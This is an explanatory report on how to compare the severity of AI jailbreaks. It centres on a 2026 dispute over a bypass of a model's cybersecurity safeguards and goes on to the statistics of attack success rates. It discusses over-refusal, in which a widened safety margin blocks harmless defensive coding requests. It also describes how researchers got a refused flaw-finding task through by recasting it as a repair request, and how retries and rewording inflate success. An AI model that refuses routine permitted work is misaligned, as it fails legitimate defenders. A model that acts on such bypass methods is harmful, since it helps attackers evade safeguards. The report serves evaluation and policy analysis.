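# Comparing the severity of jailbreaks across AI models, and checking developers' claims that rivals are equally vulnerable

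## What a jailbreak is and what its severity could mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as writing attack software or giving instructions for a chemical weapon. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse that a developer puts around a model. Developers do not expect to get rid of jailbreaks altogether. Making any model fully robust is probably impossible, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement from the company that makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise expects some broad jailbreaks to exist for any model, as it wrote in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safety tests.)

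Arguments about jailbreaks are usually about how severe a particular one is and whether competing models share it. The industry has no agreed way to settle either question. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Anthropic responded that other models could do the same things the jailbreak made possible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute weeks after the restriction.

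### The layers around a model

Refusal training is the innermost safeguard. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and that tendency becomes part of the model's files. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, has little else to protect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, and that whoever runs the files can switch off the other safeguards.

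A developer that hosts its own model can add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two stages for cybersecurity. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity as it works, screens all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a trained language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. If it does, the user on most interfaces gets an answer from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is called fallback. A tester may mistake a fluent answer from the weaker model for a successful attack on the stronger one.

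OpenAI built something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. In a second system, a fast classifier scans every conversation and flags those that involve biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower "safety reasoner" then blocks high-risk answers in the flagged conversations.

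Developers also use monitoring and account controls that extend beyond a single conversation. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, and the company can restrict, suspend or ban it. An attacker who needs two hundred tries has to make them without losing the account. OpenAI and Anthropic also use account controls to give vetted customers a version with fewer blocks. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable 5, with full safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners.

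Researchers divide the layers more finely. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six stages, including rewriting the user's prompt to neutralise it and having a second model revise the answer. The most important point for comparing companies is that a jailbreak may get past one layer and fail at the next.

The definition of a jailbreak was at issue in a dispute during the week of Fable 5's release. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that the hacker had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, and had not bypassed the independent classifiers. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general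 information already in public sources. By Anthropic's account, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

That definition is narrow, and the company that gave it had an interest in the outcome. Three weeks later Anthropic was using a broader one, under which even a technique that unlocks nothing dangerous counts as a "minor" jailbreak. The broader definition is better for comparisons because it separates whether somebody got past a safeguard from whether it mattered. Neither screenshots nor a company's assurance can show which layers an attack passed.

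OpenAI has published results for one jailbreak of GPT-5.6. It spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for jailbreaks, then ran the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the odd prompting had barely reduced its ability. The same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks with an early version of the safeguards running, and on none after further fixes. These results cover only one attack on one model. The last is the least informative, because OpenAI already knew about this attack when it strengthened the safeguards, and a different attack might do better.

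The same system card contains a separate jailbreak test that, as OpenAI states plainly, leaves out the full set of production safeguards and so measures only the model's own resistance. That score is not directly comparable with another company's result from a test with every safeguard running, because that result reflects the model and its safeguards together.

Developers also differ in which requests they block. Anthropic blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Getting the model to answer a request within the margin still counts as a jailbreak. The same request needs no jailbreak on a model that allows it, so a cautious developer may have more reported jailbreaks than a permissive one.

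### Harness and grader

Jailbreak test results depend as much on the harness and the grader as on the model. The harness is the software and settings used to run the test, including the tools the model may use, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), retries and time limits. The grader is the person, rule or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak.

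Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, show how a harness can change a model's score. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The model had up to 300 turns to build an attack on each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one version of the test, if the model stopped early without full success, the harness sent it a message to keep trying. This change to the harness alone raised the average score slightly, from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. Anthropic cautioned that its scores might not be comparable with public leaderboard entries produced under other conditions.

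ExploitBench has the easiest kind of grader, a program that checks whether the attack ran. Most jailbreak tests have to grade prose. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested models from four companies. A small OpenAI model scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass on all three to count as a successful jailbreak. A grader that checked only for compliance would have counted at least as many successes from the same answers, and probably more.

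### Four quantities called severity

When somebody calls one jailbreak more severe than another, they may have any of four quantities in mind.

The most familiar measure of a jailbreak's severity is how often it works. Testers report this as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which the grader judges that the attack succeeded. The rate depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets on each request before it counts as a failure.

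Severity could also mean how much effort the attack takes to find. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found a working attack on biological misuse for both. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. Once found, the two attacks performed similarly, so the models would have looked equally weak in a table of success rates, despite the fortyfold difference in the time needed to find the attacks. FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding a broad jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and at more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI had found none. These figures assume the attacker uses FAR.AI's own toolkit. The difficulty of finding an attack also protects a model only until someone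 publishes the technique.

Severity could also mean breadth, or how many kinds of request the attack works on. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI worries about these more than narrow ones because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the company argues, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. The basic point seems right, but "exponentially" looks too strong, because costs would rise roughly in proportion to the number of jailbreaks unless each failure sent the attacker back to the start.

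Testers set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". In the FAR.AI test, Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. OpenAI first asks its outside testers for forbidden output on "multiple examples", then tries the attack on longer tasks. UK AISI looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An attack that worked on 60% of requests in each domain would fail the FAR.AI test but might well pass OpenAI's first screen.

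The last quantity is how much harm the answers add. This is usually called capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. It is measured against a baseline of other tools and models, so it can fall to zero if they catch up, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. The other three quantities don't measure it. UK AISI warns that its own compliance figures may not indicate risk, because they don't measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

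Anthropic has drafted a scale that divides severity slightly differently. It scores capability gain and breadth, and it splits effort into how hard the technique is to obtain and how hard it is to turn into an attack. It doesn't score the success rate separately, but accounts for it through the number of retries an attacker needs.

The four quantities may not agree. Suppose testers have found one jailbreak for each of two invented models, Alder and Birch. The domain has ten equally common kinds of harmful request.

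| | Alder | Birch | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the attack works, on the kinds of request it opens | 90% of attempts | 30% of attempts | Alder |
| Effort to find it | 20 minutes, adapting a public prompt | 40 hours of expert work | Alder |
| Kinds of request it opens | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Birch |
| What the answers add | Nothing beyond a web search | Weeks of work saved for a specialist | Birch |

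Birch's developer could truthfully say that attacks on its model succeed a third as often as attacks on Alder and take 120 times as long to find. Alder's developer could truthfully reply that nobody has got anything dangerous out of Alder. If the tester averages over the whole domain, the success rate favours Alder too, since the attack on Alder then works on 9% of attempts (90% of one tenth) and the attack on Birch on 27% (30% of nine tenths).

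On these numbers, Birch has the worse problem. A 30% success rate only briefly delays an attacker who can retry, and 40 hours is not long to spend to get weeks of specialist work. But that is a judgement about attackers, and it could be reversed if Birch's developer reliably banned accounts after two or three blocked requests.

### Three things "the same vulnerability" could mean

A developer whose model has been jailbroken will sometimes say that rivals have the same vulnerability. The phrase covers three different claims.

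The claim that a rival is equally vulnerable may mean that the rival's model gives the same answer without a jailbreak. To show this, a tester would give the plain request to the rival's public product and check that the answer matches the jailbroken model's. A match would be good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little new capability, since they could have got the same help elsewhere without one. It would not show a flaw in the rival's safeguards, because the rival may have chosen to allow the request.

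The developer may instead mean that the same technique works on the rival. The evidence would be that the rival's product refuses the plain request but complies when the tester applies the technique, with the same attempt budget and grader as in the original test. The first model's failure isn't enough to show this. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates across the models and domains they compared, while others raised them for some models or domains but had little effect or even lowered them for others.

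It is also hard to say what counts as the "same" jailbreak. Companies patch the exact wording of well-known attacks, so Timm and colleagues rebuilt the underlying mechanism in new words instead of copying public prompts. A rival model that blocks the original wording may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. But the more a tester rewrites the attack to suit the rival, the weaker the evidence that both models are vulnerable to the same technique.

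The weakest version of the claim that a rival is equally vulnerable is that some jailbreak technique works on the rival's model. Any reproducible jailbreak of the rival's public product would establish this. It is very likely true of any model a developer might name. By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including one that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and one that took more than 7 hours.

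## Anthropic's claim that other models matched the Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 restriction by saying that other models could already do what the jailbreak had made possible. This was a claim about capability gain, but in the argument that June it was easy to confuse with a claim that rivals' safeguards had the same weakness.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards such a model could help attackers cause serious damage, and it described the new safeguards as strong enough for a general release. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had drawn about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reported that participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal one. In Anthropic's own automated test, which used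 mostly simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. UK AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

In another test before the launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether the partner asked plainly or used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Amazon's researchers later got their results by instead using a request that defenders make every day.

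Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced how Amazon's finding reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs, were a concern.

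Accounts differ on why Amazon was testing the model. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. None of these companies has a published finding to compare with Amazon's.

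On Friday 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Officials told Axios they had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. a Commerce Department letter arrived, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

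Anthropic published its first version of the comparison that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described a demonstration in which the technique had turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company said it had found that other public models could discover them too, "without requiring a bypass", and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the same level of capability. The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic promised more details within 24 hours.

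Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

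### What Anthropic tested

According to the 30 June account, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on both tasks and named those that succeeded.

| Model | Developer | Named as finding the same flaws | Named as reproducing the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
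| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | No | Yes |

Five of the eight named models are Anthropic's own, and none comes from Google or xAI. Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, but only that "many less capable models" could find the flaws, so some of the models it tested may have missed some of them. A "no" in the table means only that Anthropic did not name the model. The model may have failed, or Anthropic may not have tested it or may have left it off the list.

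Taken at face value, these results mean that someone could have found these particular flaws with a public product, without jailbreaking Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is also Fable 5's fallback, so a user whom Fable 5 had refused might have learned about the same flaws from Opus 4.8. For the material in Amazon's report, the jailbreak seems to have added almost no capability.

The results don't show that OpenAI's safeguards failed. Anthropic was careful on this point in its written statement, which said that the other models needed no bypass. According to Axios, Anthropic officials had been less precise in calls with the administration, saying that the jailbreak "could be achieved with other models". A listener could easily take that to mean that rivals' safeguards had the same weakness.

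Some outside support for Anthropic also relied on what rival models could probably do. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security think tank at Georgetown University, as saying the government should expect OpenAI and Google models to be "capable of similar things". Her expectation is informed and quite likely correct, but she did not describe a test of any Google model.

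Anthropic wrote that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and developers tend to summarise their examiners' findings as favourably as they fairly can. Even a full endorsement from CAISI would apply to Fable 5's safeguards and would not show whether GPT-5.5 could match the jailbreak.

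The government's decision to lift the controls does not confirm Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things either. Officials may have accepted the claim, but they may equally have been satisfied by the new classifier Anthropic built in the meantime, or by its promises of earlier government access to future models.

### The officials' case

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, set out the administration's position on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government imposed the controls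 "reluctantly".

Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for saying that a bypass of the barrier around Mythos was minor, after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", which Sacks argued could only be called serious.

A senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". The official said the company had dismissed the first warnings and damaged the government's trust. Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details of the problem and that the company never refused to fix anything. Neither side has released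 a record of the calls.

Much of this case is about Anthropic's conduct, which its tests can't settle. A company could be right that a jailbreak is trivial and still be wrong to keep the model running while the government checks. The blogger thezvi takes roughly this view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, calling the government's technical case nonsense but arguing that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down before disputing it.

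An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This claim and Anthropic's can both be true, because the official was talking about the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was talking about the answers in Amazon's report. The official's claim has support from Anthropic, which wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model scores "far ahead" of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills like exploit development.

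Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that is true, Anthropic's comparison is wrong, because its own tests show that Opus 4.8 lacks those abilities. Nobody has published evidence for this report, and it does not match the description given by the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report.

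### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

That expert is Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic privately showed her the report. Her account, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the most detailed public description of what Amazon's researchers did.

The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code. They used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

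Moussouris saw this as ordinary defence, because people who maintain software need a model that can find a flaw, explain why it matters, repair it and check the repair. She argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at that job, and that foreign and open-weight models beyond US export controls would match Fable and Mythos within months. She had written "It's not a jailbreak" two days earlier, according to *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026).

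This was a jailbreak under a broad definition, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much of what it had refused when the researchers rephrased it. Moussouris's stronger point is that Fable 5 should not have refused at all. Anthropic came close to agreeing. On 30 June it described the behaviour as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work and fell within Fable 5's safety margin.

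Her description also complicates Anthropic's first statement, in which the company called the flaws "previously known". Only the researchers knew about the flaws they planted in new code, so a model could not have read about them beforehand. Anthropic may have been describing a demonstration that used only the catalogued flaws. If other models also found the planted ones, Anthropic's comparison is somewhat stronger than its first statement suggested, because those models could not have relied on memory.

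A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker may also learn where someone else's software is weak by asking for repairs to it. Moussouris answered that defenders gain more from this than attackers do. Many in her profession agree, but this is a judgement that Amazon's report can't confirm or refute.

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report and says it blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It has not said how many attempts the figure is based on or whether they included reworded versions of the request. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the classifier filters requests without changing the model's abilities, so an attacker could still reach them with a technique it doesn't recognise.

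As Moussouris had predicted, the fix has made Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The 99% figure therefore shows how reliably one technique fails on Fable 5, but it is a poor measure of how much harder the flaws have become to find.

### What each party stood to gain

Anthropic had the most to lose from a finding that the jailbreak was serious. Herrera and Nolan reported that it had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to list its shares. Its best product was also off the market. Anthropic chose which models to test, which results to publish and which outside expert would see the report.

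The administration had to justify an unprecedented order, and it was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks said the export controls were unrelated to that conflict, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

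Amazon's interests conflict, so they give it no obvious motive to exaggerate the finding or play it down. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its models through Amazon's cloud service, so the shutdown cost Amazon money. But Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and its government customers gave it a reason to pass on a warning promptly. Amazon held the original evidence. In its public comment, it said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

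OpenAI had little reason to help settle the matter. Its models stayed on sale while Anthropic's best ones were switched off, and confirming that GPT-5.5 could do the same things might have led to it being switched off too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said nothing publicly about the dispute in its first week.

Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She has long-standing views on the subject, having spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from an earlier set of international export controls. That experience makes her well qualified to assess the report, but it also means Anthropic could expect her to be sympathetic.

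### Could anyone repeat the tests?

An outsider checking Anthropic's comparison would need to give the same models the same task under the same conditions. Anthropic named the models and reported the outcome, but published almost nothing about the conditions.

| What a checker needs | Why it matters | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | A more pointed question makes the task easier | A general description of the technique used on Fable 5, and no prompts for the other models |
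| The number of tries | A weak model may succeed once in many attempts | Nothing |
| Any hints about where the flaws lay | Finding a flaw in one file is easier than finding it in a whole program | Nothing |
| False alarms | A model can find every real flaw by flagging nearly everything | Nothing |
| The harness | Tools and time limits can decide whether a model succeeds | Nothing |
| Whether rivals' safeguards were on | Only the public product shows what an ordinary user could get | A statement that other models needed no bypass, without details of the versions tested |

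The number of attempts matters because Anthropic wrote that the other models "could" identify the flaws. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw every time and a rival finds it on one attempt in ten. Over 20 independent attempts, the rival has an 88% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). A tester could then truthfully report that both models can identify the flaw, though an attacker would much prefer Fable 5.

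Hints are a particular worry in a replication because the testers already know what the models are supposed to find. Anthropic's staff had read the report before they ran their tests. They may have given each model a whole program with no guidance, or only the few hundred lines that contained the flaw. Giving only those lines would be fair only if Amazon's researchers had done the same with Fable 5, and neither team's procedure is public.

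False alarms affect how much the answers are worth. If one model reports four flaws and all four are real, an attacker can start work at once. If another reports 200 and the same four are among them, the attacker has 196 dead ends to work through first. Both models have identified the same flaws. (These numbers are invented.)

Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold the prompts, since publishing them would have shown everyone how to repeat the bypass. But it could have published the number of tries, the count of false alarms and the state of the rivals' safeguards without helping an attacker.

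CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security professionals signed an open letter saying GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce the findings. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. They knew from daily work what these models can do with code, so the letter is good evidence that all the models can do this general kind of task. It doesn't independently confirm that the models would find the particular flaws, because her colleagues couldn't have known that without reading the report.

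Anthropic's claim is still probably true. Several of the models it named are public, so anyone with the report, including Amazon and the government, could catch a false statement about them. The task, as Moussouris describes it, also sounds well within the ability of a good coding model in mid-2026. But outsiders can't tell how close the match was.

### Why a match on a few flaws sets no upper limit

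Even if every detail in the table were public and the match were exact, the comparison would cover only the flaws in one report. Amazon's researchers showed that their technique could get at least this much out of Fable 5, but a demonstration of this kind can't rule out that it could get more.

In an invented example, a large program contains 100 undiscovered flaws. Fable 5 with the bypass could find 60 of them, and a rival could find 20, all among the 60. A team that checks five easy flaws will see both models find all five, but it would see the same result if Fable 5 could find only 20. The test therefore can't show whether Fable 5 with the bypass can find more flaws than the rival, which is the case that should cause concern.

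The tasks in Amazon's report were probably easy in this sense. All eight models that Anthropic named reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, which is small and fairly old. Yet Anthropic had already found in its own tests that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. The demonstration didn't reveal that difference, so the fact that every model reproduced it doesn't show that the strongest model can do no more than the others.

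The choice of code probably contributed. Researchers like to use catalogued or planted flaws because they know the right answers and can score results. But people have already found the catalogued ones, and the descriptions and repairs may be in the models' training data. Much of the alarm about Mythos came from its ability to find flaws that nobody knew about, even in code that experts had studied for decades, and to link several of them into a complete attack. Having a model repair catalogued flaws one at a time tests neither ability.

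thezvi puts the government's best argument in terms of a bear that has escaped from its cage and eaten two flowers. That the bear has hurt no one so far is not very reassuring. The post accepts this reasoning for many safety failures and rejects it here, on the grounds that nothing had escaped. If the attacker still has to work out where the weakness was and then build the exploit, the post argues, Fable 5 offers no meaningful advantage over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

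Anthropic similarly replied that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" and gave access to only one behaviour in the safety margin. This is plausible given how the safeguards work. A request to repair code looks harmless, which is presumably why the classifiers let it through, but the technique offers no obvious way to disguise a request to link several flaws into an attack. Moussouris's description also supports Anthropic's claim, since the researchers had to do part of the work by hand.

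Still, the reply covers only what the technique did expose. To show that it could not expose more, someone would have to push it further and fail. Anthropic had more than two weeks, the full model and good reason to try, so its staff may well have done this, but the account of 30 June contains no such results. The most important open question is whether Fable 5 could use this bypass to find weaknesses that GPT-5.5 would miss, even if it could not build an attack. Finding them would be enough to help a skilled attacker who can write exploits without a model.

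thezvi proposed an experiment that would go a long way towards an answer. Take real software with a flaw that is still unrepaired, which Mythos found and exploited and which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Give it to people who don't know where the flaw is. Let some of them use Fable 5 with the bypass and others use the two weaker models, and compare how far they get. If the Fable 5 group does better, the bypass opened something that rivals don't offer.

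A reassuring result would require testing more than one program. If the bypass gave an advantage on one program in ten, a test on a single program would miss it 90% of the time, while a test on 30 randomly chosen programs would miss it about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The two groups would also need the same number of tries and the same tools. Few organisations outside Anthropic and the government could run such a test, because it is a much larger job than repeating the examples in a report and requires access to Mythos and to a stock of unrepaired flaws.

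Anthropic's later releases suggest that it believed its own argument. In July it released Claude Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for flaws. This was a fairly cautious step, because Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Anthropic took a bolder step with Fable 5.1, whose underlying model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on Anthropic's hacking tests. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to search source code for flaws, so users no longer need a jailbreak to make it do so.

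## What an attack success rate counts

Anthropic did not say how many tries it gave the models it compared with Fable 5. Testers who publish percentages often leave this out too, even though the number of tries can change which of two models looks weaker.

In most published tests, an attack success rate is the share of requests, not attempts, that succeed, and a request may count as a success if just one attempt gets through. A tester who makes 50 attempts on each of 100 requests and succeeds once on each can report a rate of 100%, although 98% of the attempts failed.

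*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), by six Microsoft researchers, examines when two such rates can be compared. It draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers quantify things they can't observe directly, such as democracy. It concludes that published rates often don't support claims about which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

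### What a study means to estimate

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, which is the quantity a study is meant to estimate, from the estimate, which is the number it computes. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why the difference matters with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the two figures would still estimate different things.

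A jailbreak test estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, what kinds of harmful requests the attacker makes, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of tries. Two studies that differ on any of these estimate different quantities, even if both call the result an attack success rate.

A comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful only if their estimands are worth comparing, a condition called conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Counting precisely doesn't help if the definition is bad. For example, a tester could define an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and count such answers perfectly, but the rate would have nothing to do with safety.

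### Harmful requests that break no rule

Some test sets contain "harmful" requests that are fairly innocent. In 2024 Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that large AI providers prohibit. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of these requests, and with more than 80% in some categories.

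Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why. The adult content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering these would not seem to violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading.

They checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten began with "Can you", so a model could take them as questions about its abilities. Meta's Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition".

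Another reader might classify the borderline cases differently, but even if all seven counted as violations, a fifth of the category would still be harmless.

If a test includes harmless requests, its success rates can rank two models in the wrong order. In a hypothetical test, 100 requests are harmless and 60 are dangerous. One model answers 90 of the harmless requests and 2 of the dangerous ones, for a success rate of 58%. A second model answers 50 of the harmless requests and 20 of the dangerous ones, for a rate of 44%. The second model looks safer, although it answered ten times as many dangerous requests. A developer could improve its model's score on such a test by making it refuse more harmless requests.

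Two sets of truly harmful requests may still differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories, so a test may amount to a beginner's exam on adult content and a graduate exam on hate speech. A higher rate may therefore only mean that the requests were easier, whether the comparison is between categories or between two companies that each report results on their own private set.

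### One answer against 392

The paper's clearest example of mismatched tries comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on a version of Llama 2. Their own attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The older attack uses a long automated search to find text to add to the request. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for the older one.

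For their own attack, Huang and colleagues used 49 combinations of settings and drew eight answers with each, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a grader judged it. The older attack got one answer per request, after 500 steps of search. So the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% is the chance that a single answer does. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

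The comparison can't show which attack is better, and Chouldechova and colleagues don't conclude that the older one is. They suggest that a more even test would have taken 392 of the 500 versions the older attack produced during its search and counted a success if any of them worked.

Extra tries can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. The team sent Llama 2 the 160 requests from the Chu study without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, and many of the 160 requests were harmless. Still, most of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from repeated tries.

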